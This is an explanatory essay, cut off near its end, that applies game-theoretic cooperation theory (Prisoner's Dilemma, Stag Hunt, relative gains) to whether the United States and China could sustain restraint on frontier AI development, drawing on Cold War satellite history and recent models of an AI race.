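# Repeated-game conditions for sustained cooperation among rival states, applied to frontier AI

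## What cooperation between rival states needs when nobody can enforce it

Cooperation theory is work in international relations on how states keep agreements, written or unwritten, when no higher government can enforce them. Its main tool is the repeated game, a model in which the same players face the same kind of choice again and again and can respond to one another's past conduct. Political scientists developed the theory in the 1980s to explain arms-control treaties, tariff truces and other restraints between rivals. The United States and China now face the same enforcement problem over frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time.

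### A restraint between enemies

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed an Open Skies treaty, which would have let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) explains in *Cold War in Space* that Soviet intelligence had less to gain from the treaty because the KGB already had little trouble infiltrating the American state. American U-2 planes photographed the Soviet Union without permission until a Soviet missile shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August an American Corona satellite sent back its first pictures of the country.

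Soviet officials at first objected to satellites too, arguing that such flights broke international law, although the Soviet Union had sent Sputnik over the United States in 1957 without asking. According to an American *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, they also wrote a ban on reconnaissance satellites into a draft declaration of principles. The protests stopped in 1963. Muszyński-Sulima dates the first Soviet spy satellite to the same year, while according to the defence publication War on the Rocks, both countries had spy satellites and knew of each other's by 1962. Either way, the Soviet Union dropped its objection at about the time it had satellites of its own to protect. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, a treaty limiting strategic weapons, which let each side check on the other by "national technical means of verification" and barred interference with them.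 Richard Helms, who directed the CIA at the time, told an audience at the National War College that the phrase meant satellites.

The means of attacking satellites have since spread. Thirteen countries have or are developing weapons or other tools for use against them, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), and the United States, Russia and China hold the largest arsenals. Weapons tests by those three countries and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026). Jamming of satellite navigation signals is widespread, so any remaining restraint applies more to attacks on satellites than to interference with their signals.

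No court obliged the United States or the Soviet Union to leave the other's satellites alone. The usual explanation for their restraint is an implicit threat, which Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, words as "if you try to shoot down our spy satellites, we will shoot down yours." Fearon offers this as an illustration of how such restraint might last, and the history allows another explanation. In February 1960, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 missiles able to reach the United States by 1961. A month after the first successful flight of Corona, an American spy satellite, the estimate was 10 to 25. Muszyński-Sulima credits this sort of knowledge with calming the whole rivalry. If both governments came to value being able to observe each other, neither had anything to gain by shooting down satellites, and the threat was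 unnecessary. The Soviet archives that might settle the matter remain mostly closed.

### Anarchy, cooperation and breach

Theorists of international relations use *anarchy* to mean the absence of a common government over states, not disorder. Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) lists both conflict and cooperation under it: war and concert, arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces. A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, but a state cannot hand final control over its conduct to anyone else, so it cannot guarantee that it will keep its word. The resulting doubt can block an agreement that would have left everyone better off.

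*Cooperation* means that states adjust their conduct to one another's preferences where their interests partly conflict. It does not require friendship or a signed agreement. The Soviet silence after 1963 would count, as would SALT I. A *breach*, which game theorists call defection, is breaking or refusing a shared restraint for one's own gain.

The word "partly" matters in that definition. States need no agreement where no one gains from a breach (Harmony), and no agreement is worth having for both sides where at least one prefers mutual breach to mutual cooperation (Deadlock). Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner to look for these two situations first, suspecting Deadlock when there is conflict and Harmony when there is cooperation, before crediting anyone with overcoming a temptation to breach. The satellite case shows why, since the threat that Fearon describes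 matters only if at least one government would otherwise have wanted to shoot.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once

Game theorists mostly use a story about two prisoners to study situations where cooperation would benefit both sides but does not come about by itself. The police suspect both prisoners of a major crime but have enough evidence to convict them only of a minor one. If both keep silent, both get a light sentence. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence.

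Each prisoner has four possible payoffs: T (temptation) for breaching alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual breach, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. Oye writes them DC, CC, DD and CD, with the player's own move first. A Prisoner's Dilemma is any situation in which each player ranks T best, then R, then P, then S.

Two states with spy satellites would be in a prisoner's dilemma if each government most wanted to watch the other without being watched. The numbers below are invented, and only their order comes from the definition. Each cell shows the payoff to the government whose choice is listed in that row.

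| | Rival spares its satellites | Rival attacks its satellites |
|---|---|---|
| **It spares the rival's** | R = 3 (both can see) | S = 0 (only the rival can see) |
| **It attacks the rival's** | T = 5 (only it can see) | P = 1 (neither can see) |

If the rival holds back, a government gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back too. If the rival attacks, the government gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, so the government does not have to guess what its rival will do. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

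A promise beforehand to leave the satellites alone would not help, because the two leaders would still face the same four payoffs when they had to choose. Making cooperation slightly more attractive would not help either. If R rose from 3 to 4.9, a breach would gain only 0.1, but both governments would still attack, because only the order of the payoffs matters in a single round.

Temptation and fear both push states toward mutual breach, because a state does better by breaching whether the other complies (T > R) or breaches (P > S). Stag Hunt and Chicken each have only one of these motives. In a Stag Hunt, mutual compliance (R) is the best outcome, so a state would breach only out of fear that the other will. Chicken leaves only the temptation to breach while the other complies, since mutual breach (P) is the worst outcome.

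### What repetition adds

If the two governments face the same choice every year, with no fixed end, an attack still brings 5 instead of 3 that year, but the rival can respond the next year. The simplest way to respond is Tit-for-Tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. If the attack leads to lasting mutual attacks, each government gets 1 a year instead of 3, so the attacker's one-time gain of 2 is followed by a loss of 2 every year the attacks continue.

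Whether the prospect of that loss deters a government depends on how heavily it weighs later years against this one. Game theorists call this weight the discount factor and write it as a number between 0 and 1. The size of the payoffs, which is irrelevant in a single round, now matters a lot. With R at 4.9, a government that breached would gain 0.1 once and then lose 3.9 a year.

The victim of a breach enforces cooperation by retaliating, and each side holds back because it expects the other to do so. This argument does not assume that either side has become kinder or more trusting, but it depends heavily on the victim being able to notice a breach and respond in kind.

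Game theorists have long objected that cooperation collapses if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither has any reason to hold back in that round, so neither has any reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Oye replies that governments, unlike laboratory subjects, generally do not know when the last round will come. That is true of most rivalries, though a government that believed it was about to win for good would be in something close to a last round.

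Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If two governments each expect the other to attack, both will keep attacking, because a government that holds back alone earns 0. In Chicken, repetition can do harm, because each side may refuse to give way now in order to teach the other to give way later. Oye cites experiments, starting with those that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published in 1965, in which people cooperated substantially more when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. These experiments support the basic mechanism, but they are weak evidence of how governments behave.

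### The three conditions and where they come from

Oye sorts the circumstances that favour cooperation into three categories. *Payoff structure* is what each state gains and loses from each outcome. Cooperation is easier when the gap between R and P is wide and the gap between T and S is narrow. The *shadow of the future* is the influence of expected future dealings on a state's present behaviour. It is weaker, for instance, for a leader in a final term. The *number of players* matters because each additional state makes it harder to identify a common interest and agree on terms. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to resolve, with the crisis of July 1914, which involved many.

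The middle condition owes most to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) modelled self-interested individuals as a population who meet in pairs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked when they would come to cooperate without a central authority. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) added a computer tournament between strategies, in which Tit-for-Tat did best. Scholars of international politics used this work to answer realists, who stress power and insecurity. Realists accepted that states can cooperate when they only need to coordinate, for example on telecommunications standards, but thought the Prisoner's Dilemma was harder to escape and more typical of world politics. The scholars replied that states usually meet the same rivals on the same issues many times.

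The fullest attempt to test this on real cases filled the October 1985 issue of *World Politics*, a Princeton journal that Oye helped to edit. Princeton University Press reprinted it in 1986 as the book *Cooperation under Anarchy*. The collection opened with two theoretical essays, by Oye and by Duncan Snidal, followed by three studies of security and three of economics. The studies all used the same three conditions, on the reasoning that a common framework would reveal parallels between war and trade that the two fields' separate vocabularies had hidden.

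Some studies examine cases where cooperation succeeded. Robert Jervis argued that the great powers managed their relations in concert from 1815 to 1854 because their long war to stop Napoleon from dominating Europe had given them more to lose if the winning coalition fell apart. Similar attempts after each of the two world wars collapsed. Charles Lipson studied the rescheduling of government debts, which needed the consent of hundreds of banks. The large banks dealt with one another daily and could return favours or injuries. Small banks were more likely to hold out, but the large ones used domestic ties to get them to agree.

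Cooperation failed in other cases. Stephen Van Evera traced the failure of 1914 to misperceptions that damaged all three conditions, among them that states overestimated the advantages of attacking and the hostility of their neighbours. Of the trade wars John Conybeare studied, the one between England and the Hanse, a league of northern European trading towns, most challenges the idea that repetition alone produces cooperation. They fought over commerce on and off from 1300 to 1700, in one of the longest repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in history, and never settled into cooperation. Conybeare blames the costs of reaching and running agreements, merchants seeking private privileges, and economic recession.

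The other two studies examined mixed records of cooperation. Oye studied how Britain, France and the United States moved in and out of monetary cooperation between 1929 and 1937. George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson compared unilateral gestures, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation as ways of slowing arms races, and found that the results depended heavily on the rivals' preferences and on how well each could interpret the other's conduct.

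In the closing essay, *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Robert Keohane concluded that the three conditions explain cooperation and discord "to a considerable extent". They added that perceptions are always significant and often decisive, and that institutions and links between issues affect whether reciprocity works. The point about perceptions matters a great deal because a government acts on the payoffs it believes it faces. Oye called the six studies a limited trial, which seems right. The researchers knew how each episode had ended, and Downs and colleagues studied only arms races that had not led to war. The collection shows that the conditions can make sense of both success and failure, but not how often they would have predicted either.

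Oye also treats each condition as something states can try to change. In the satellite case, for example, SALT I lowered the payoff from a breach by barring interference with the means of verification. A government that blinded its rival's satellites would then have put an arms treaty at risk as well as its own satellites.

### The order in which to judge a rivalry

The ranking of outcomes has to come first, because it determines whether repetition can help at all and how much the future must count if it does. It is also the step most open to dispute. Fearon complains that cooperation theory gave no guidance on how to assign preferences to states, so that most of the real argument ends up there. The rest can follow in this order:

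1. Fix who the players are and what would count as a breach, then rank T, R, P and S for each state separately, allowing for any concern about its position relative to the rival. If the result is Harmony or Deadlock, stop.
2. Calculate from the payoffs how much the future would have to count for restraint to hold.
3. Check whether the rivalry is likely to go on, with similar stakes, for long enough to give the future that much weight.
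4. Count the states whose restraint matters, and ask whether they could see a breach, aim a punishment at the violator, and find someone willing to carry it out (the sanctioning problem).
5. Ask whether the states could agree on terms in the first place, since there are usually many possible agreements and each side will prefer a different one.
6. Where the answer to any of these is unfavourable, look for what the states themselves could alter, and then judge the rivalry again with the altered payoffs, horizon or number of players.

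## Ranking the four outcomes for each state

### What would count as a breach

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a Basic Principles Agreement on how they would behave during détente, the easing of the Cold War. Oye notes that they held "markedly different definitions" of what would violate it, so either could feel cheated by conduct that the other thought was allowed. A government cannot say what it would gain from a breach until it knows which acts are breaches. "Cooperation on AI" could refer to at least three restraints.

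The main agreement would limit how far or how fast AI capability advances. A state breaches it by *racing*, which means developing AI at full speed, after agreeing to *pacing*, which means holding development to what safety work can support. This limit should be narrower. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, would apply it only to projects to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because soldiers and civilians will use much the same general-purpose systems.

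States could also agree to warn each other of incidents, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer control, and a state would break this agreement by staying silent. Or they could agree not to steal each other's model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief use it without paying to train it. A government might want one of these agreements and refuse another, so each needs its own ranking.

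### The five games

A state's ranking of T, R, P and S shows why it might breach and whether repeated dealings could dissuade it. The table lists the best outcome first.

| Game | Ranking | Why a state might breach | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | R above T, and S above P | It has no reason to | None, since states comply anyway |
| Stag Hunt | R, T, P, S | Fear that the other will | Helps, by letting each side build a record |
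| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Hope that the other will give way | Can help or harm |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T, R, P, S | Both temptation and fear | Can make restraint pay |
| Deadlock | P above R for at least one state | It prefers to go without restraint | None, since the states have nothing to agree on |

Oye's example of Harmony is a world of pure free-traders, who believe that open markets are best for their own country even if every other country closes its markets. They would need no trade treaty. A state that believes in self-sufficiency prefers mutual protection to mutual openness, which is Deadlock. Repetition does not help in Deadlock, because the usual threat in a repeated game is to answer a breach with a breach, and this state would welcome the mutual protection that followed.

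The Stag Hunt takes its name from hunters who have surrounded a stag. If all of them hold their places, all eat well. If one leaves to chase a passing rabbit, that hunter eats lightly, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so a hunter leaves only when unsure that the others will stay. If the same group hunts together every week, each has a reason to build a reputation for reliability, and the doubt shrinks.

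In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other down the middle of a road, and whoever swerves loses face. Suppose that T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. A driver who convinced the other that they would never swerve would collect 5 in every later round instead of 3. If that took three crashes, the driver would lose 9 compared with both swerving, and the extra 2 a round would make up the loss by the fifth round afterwards. The longer the series, the more a driver stands to gain this way, but if both drivers try it, they keep crashing. Oye thinks that a credible policy of Tit-for-Tat can remove the incentive, because a driver who expects a crash in return for every refusal to swerve has nothing to gain by refusing. The policy is hard to make credible, though, because whoever carries out the threat crashes too.

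Two states may rank the outcomes differently, so one may see a Stag Hunt where the other sees a Prisoner's Dilemma. If even one state prefers mutual breach, the result is Deadlock. A state's ranking can also change if it cares about its position relative to its rival. The table also simplifies the problem by including only one restraint, which states accept or refuse, whereas in Fearon's account states first have to bargain over which restraint to adopt.

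### Warnings and stolen weights

Incident warnings could fall into several of these games, depending on the incident. If an uncontrolled AI system could spread from one country to the other, the country where it started would want help even from a rival that had never warned it of anything, which makes the game Harmony. If the incident showed only that a laboratory had poor security, its government would rather stay silent and still hear about the rival's failures, which is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

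Rivals have sometimes found it worthwhile to explain themselves. Jervis's *From Balance to Concert* reports that after 1815 the European powers often told one another about plans they knew the others would dislike, giving up surprise to learn how the others would respond. SALT I led to a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials confidentially exchanged technical information about compliance. Sometimes one side stopped or changed an activity that looked like a violation, and sometimes it persuaded the other that the activity was allowed. The commission dealt with conduct under a treaty both sides wanted to keep, which is easier to discuss than an accident that embarrasses one of them.

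Theft of weights looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma between two equally advanced countries, since each would most like to steal without being robbed. A country that is behind has more to take than to lose, so it may prefer mutual theft to mutual restraint, in which case the game is Deadlock. Katzke and Futerman argue that preventing theft could endanger the leading country, because a rival that cannot keep pace by stealing the results of a superintelligence project may decide to attack the project before it succeeds. They point out that the Soviet Union obtained key information from the Manhattan Project. On their reasoning, a rival that gave up theft but still feared the project would have lost its less violent option.

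### Suspecting Deadlock

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, objected to the habit of blaming conflict on anarchy rather than on the aggressive aims of governments, and argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt usually describe such conflicts badly. Wagner advised suspecting Deadlock wherever there is conflict, which Oye compares to teaching medical students to think of a horse before a zebra when they hear hoofbeats. The diagnosis affects the remedy, because better inspection can help only when both states want a limit.

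The disarmament talks of 1955 show how easily an outsider can misjudge a state's ranking. By May of that year, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the talks then failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so the game was Deadlock. From outside, both sides had seemed to want a treaty but not to trust each other enough to get one. The US government did not release one of the documents, a June 1955 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to the President, in full until July 1989.

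Evangelista also objects to treating a government as one player with one ranking, and stresses domestic pressure to arm. The State and Defense Departments set out their disagreements over arms control in a working paper of December 1954. A ranking for "the United States" is therefore a judgement about which officials will prevail.

The same suspicion applies to arms races in general. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, worked out each side's preferences separately before combining them into games. They set Chicken aside as too unstable to represent a long race. This makes sense because in Chicken a state does better to give way if its rival never will, so one side should soon drop out. *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* concluded from their study that arms races are often Deadlock.

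That is a reason for caution about AI, but a race does not prove Deadlock. Downs and colleagues found that poorly informed states can race under some preferences that would not cause a race if they were fully informed. Two governments may each want a limit and still race because neither can tell whether the other is keeping to it. An outside observer cannot distinguish this from Deadlock until somebody offers a limit that both sides could check.

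### Payoffs as governments perceive them

A government can change how it ranks the outcomes even when weapons and borders stay the same. Jervis, in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, criticizes work on anarchy for taking preferences as given. The Concert of Europe, the great powers' system of joint management after 1815, is a good example of preferences changing and then changing back.

Jervis thinks the concert's strongest form lasted only until 1822. The war against Napoleon changed all four payoffs. Mutual breach looked worse, because a quarrel among the victors might let France try again and because statesmen believed that wars and revolutions caused each other. Mutual cooperation looked better, because each power now wanted its partners strong enough to help contain France. Being cheated was less frightening, because each power could expect other members of the coalition to help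 it. Cheating also offered less, partly because the victors had written the peace terms and were fairly content with them.

Fear of revolution united even rivals. In 1854 the King of Prussia wrote that he would fight to protect "inconvenient, intriguing Austria" from revolution, citing self-preservation. The powers also largely stopped stirring up unrest in one another's territory, which had been a common tactic.

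The effect wore off as memories of the war faded. Each power came to believe that it was sacrificing more than the others, France looked less dangerous, and a generation that had not fought took office. Some statesmen also took cooperation for granted. In the late 1840s the French prime minister competed with Britain for influence in Spain, assuming that the British would tolerate it, and relations between the two countries broke down.

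*Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* treats the victors' situation as a temporary Stag Hunt. Jervis more cautiously describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation had become easier. Each power may still have preferred cheating while the others cooperated to mutual cooperation, but only slightly, and it stood to lose a great deal if the system collapsed. The evidence fits Jervis's version better, because French conduct over Spain seems to have been driven by temptation rather than fear, and a Stag Hunt contains no temptation to cheat.

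The danger of losing control over AI could make each rival care whether the other stays safe, as the danger of revolution did in 1815. But the statesmen of 1815 had just lived through a generation of war and upheaval, while governments today would have to act on a forecast, which is easier to dispute than experience.

### The case for racing

Advocates of a race to superintelligence start from the military value of the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority." The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire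 artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman quote all three to argue against them.

Advocates of racing argue that the United States should race because racing is better for it whatever China does. If China holds back, an American project gives the United States and its allies a lasting advantage. If China races, an American pause leaves the United States at China's mercy. Many advocates add that a country well ahead, unlike one level with its rival, can slow down near the end and use its lead to work on safety.

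In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a simpler version of the argument. According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, it said that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." As evidence, the think tank noted that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

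Most of this supports only half of the conclusion that racing is best for the United States whatever China does. If pausing alone would be a disaster, then P is above S, but that is true in a Stag Hunt as well as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Advocates of racing must also show that T is above R, meaning that the United States would rather build superintelligence alone than have neither country build it. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's remarks bear on this second claim because they describe what a winner would gain, but the think tank's objection is about a country that stops alone.

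### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman accept the advocates' two assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. (Whether a lead in AI would be decisive is a separate dispute.) They argue that these assumptions make winning the race nearly as dangerous as losing it.

The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expected its rival's project to cancel its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The second is loss of control. A system strong enough to defeat great powers could also destroy the state that built it. It could give one country a sudden advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. The third is that whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country as well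 as others, so a successful American project might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

If these dangers are serious enough, R is above T and the game is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for breaching alone, 1 for mutual breach and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and contradicts their text.) If a state thinks its rival will comply with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and a breach is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is more than 1/9, so a state should comply even if it thinks its rival has only a 12 per cent chance of complying. They conclude that even far from perfect inspection could be good enough.

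This result depends almost entirely on the gap between 10 and 2. If the values were 10 and 9 instead, a breach would be worth 1 + 8p, and p would have to exceed one half. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. That is true of the type of game, but their confidence in weak inspection depends on a strong preference.

Their three dangers also lower T less than they lower P. Pressure to cut corners is greatest when both sides race, and a state racing alone would have more time for safety. Concentrated power harms citizens, but the leaders who expected to hold that power might not see it as a harm. A lone racer would still face the danger of attack if its rival noticed the project in time. It would also face part of the danger of losing control, since they expect AI abilities to grow very fast in any case.

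They also give an example in which racing is rational. A country estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing carries half the risk of disaster. They answer that an agreement could lower the 20 per cent. So this country is racing because it does not trust China, as a hunter might in a Stag Hunt, and it would stop if the chance of a Chinese superintelligence fell below 10 per cent.

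### Four worlds

Whether T really is below R depends on quantities that Katzke and Futerman leave vague. Roussel and colleagues give them values in a model of two states that each choose, once, to pause or to race. The pause is a temporary halt to make superintelligence as safe as possible, and one state still gets there first. The model has four variables:

- the capability gap, which is how far the leading state is ahead in such things as computing power and research;
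- the winner's advantage W, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost C of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty σ, which reduces how much a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.

A winner that has paused never loses control. A winner that has raced loses control with a probability of 15 per cent, and both states then pay C. The value of s is therefore 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. If s is the state's own value and s′ its rival's, its expected payoff is

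Pr(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + Pr(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

Roussel and colleagues plot a case with two evenly matched states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause or both race, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 82 per cent of the time. When C is 1, its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, which is more than the 0.50 from a mutual pause. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way.

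| Cost of lost control (C) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag Hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

The game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt when C reaches about 1.6, and to Harmony at about 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call the corresponding worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Either reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 or doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, because a state has less reason to race when the prize is smaller or when racing does less to improve its odds.

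The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state has a clear lead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both pause, and C is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The state behind does best to race, since that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Evenly matched states with the same C would be in a Stag Hunt. A large lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and its rival less willing, so it may not provide the extra time for safety that some people hope for.

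The 15 per cent figure is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. The median forecast of the chance of human extinction in these surveys is often around 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a catastrophe on that scale. If racing carried a risk of only 5 per cent, the Prisoner's Dilemma would last until C reached about 2.9. Governments may also disagree about the risk, but the model uses the same figure for both states.

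The model also cannot produce Deadlock. When both states race, the extra speed cancels out and each has the same chance of winning as if both had paused, so mutual racing only adds danger. A real government might prefer mutual racing to get the economic benefits sooner, or because it expected a pause to let its rival catch up, but the model leaves out both motives. It can show when mutual restraint would survive temptation and fear, but anyone who applies it has already assumed that both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

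### Where the readings part

In all three readings, pausing alone against a determined racer is very bad, except perhaps if losing control would be many times worse than winning would be good. The readings differ on whether a state would still race if it were sure its rival would hold back, which is the comparison between T and R. The answer depends largely on how much worse an uncontrolled superintelligence would be than a rival's victory.

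In Katzke and Futerman's example of rational racing, a rival's victory and a global catastrophe are equally bad. In Roussel and colleagues' model with W = 1, that means C = 0, so T is 0.69, R is 0.50, and racing is the dominant choice for evenly matched states. The physicist Arthur Compton held the opposite view. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. A government that agreed with Compton would have a very high C and would pause even if its rival did not.

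The two papers also mean different things by mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman mean that nobody builds superintelligence, so neither state can dominate the other, and a state that cares mainly about survival has little reason to build it alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses along with an equal rival still has a 50 per cent chance of losing everything to that rival, even if the rival did nothing wrong. This makes a pause less attractive than a lasting ban, which is another reason to define the restraint before ranking the outcomes.

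### Official statements about the danger

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would move the game toward a Stag Hunt. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The next month 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. By May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

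These are weak evidence about the ranking. A government that thinks catastrophe is possible has a C above zero, but in the model the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma until C is well above zero. Concern has also not risen steadily. The congressional commission recommended its Manhattan Project a year after the Bletchley Declaration, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Katzke and Futerman cite Chinese strategists who emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability," which depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. That suggests China would regard an American monopoly on superintelligence as intolerable, which would be true in either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

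The 1955 talks give reason not to infer preferences from public positions at all, since the United States was negotiating over a treaty that, on Evangelista's evidence, it did not want. A government's response to a concrete offer would reveal more. If offered a limit on AI development that both sides could check, a government in a Stag Hunt should accept it and comply. One in a Prisoner's Dilemma may accept it and then look for a way around the inspections, and one that prefers the race will probably keep objecting to the terms however much the other side concedes.

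## How concern for relative position changes the ranking

A government might expect to gain from a limit on AI and still refuse it because its rival would gain more. Theorists call a state's gains compared with its rival's *relative gains*, and realists have put them at the centre of their case against cooperation theory.

### Grieco's objection

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argues that deterring cheats, the main way cooperation theorists hoped to overcome the effects of anarchy, solves only part of the problem. With no government above it, a state has to allow for the chance that a partner will later attack it, and a partner that has gained more from an agreement would then be stronger, even if both sides had kept to the terms. Grieco therefore expects a state to refuse or leave an agreement when it thinks its partners are gaining more, even if its own gains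 are large.

Grieco puts this into a formula for the value that a state places on an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff. At k = 1, it minds each point of the rival's lead as much as losing a point of its own. Grieco expects k to stay above zero even between allies, and to rise if the state is in decline or if its partner could easily convert the gains into military strength.

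In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0, the formula does not change R or P, because two states that make the same choice get the same payoff. T becomes 5 + 5k and S becomes −5k.

| k | T | R | P | S | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 | −5 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 1 | −10 | 0.86 |

The order of the payoffs is the same at every k, so the game is always a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation changes with k. A government that values next year's payoff at 80 per cent of this year's would hold back at k = 1 and breach at k = 2.

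If a state cared only about the gap, the two sides would have no common interest. Axelrod conceded in a footnote to *The Evolution of Cooperation* that the game then becomes zero-sum, and constant breach is the best strategy however much the future counts. Gowa (1986) quotes the footnote in a review of the book, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*. Tit-for-Tat does badly by this standard because it never breaches more often than its opponent, so it can never outscore that opponent. Gowa adds that a state can care about its rival's gains without caring only about them, which corresponds to a moderate k.

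Cooperation is harder to sustain when the gains are unequal. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives one state 3 and the other 4, while mutual breach gives each 1. The state with the smaller share values cooperation at 3 − k, where k is the weight it puts on the gap between their payoffs. If k exceeds 2, it prefers mutual breach and the game is Deadlock, even though cooperation would triple its own payoff. A smaller k also makes cooperation harder for this state. At k = 1 it needs a discount factor of at least 0.89 to keep cooperating, while the other state needs only 0.56.

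### What happens without the deal

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that the formula is milder than Grieco's description of it. If a deal gives a state 25 and its partner 60, Grieco's description implies that the state refuses, because the partner gains more. With k = 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout counts this against the formula, but the formula seems a more believable account of governments than a rule under which a state refuses any deal that gives its partner even slightly more.

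Lieshout's other, more serious objection is that Grieco considers the gap a deal would create but neglects what would happen without the deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, and still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy.

The same point applies to less desperate cases. Suppose the earlier deal still pays 3 to one state and 4 to the other, but mutual breach now pays them 1 and 3. The state with the smaller share values the deal at 3 − k and mutual breach at 1 − 2k, so it prefers the deal at any k. It would be behind either way, but further behind without an agreement. A realist who objects that a treaty favours the rival has to show that it favours the rival more than having no treaty would.

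### Powell on force

Grieco builds the concern for relative gains into a state's preferences, whereas Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derives it from the constraints that states face. The states in Powell's model want only to do as well as possible for themselves, but they may later use force against each other. A gap in gains matters to them when the side that is ahead could use its advantage to attack without unacceptable losses. When the losses from war would be too great, they behave as if only their own gains counted.

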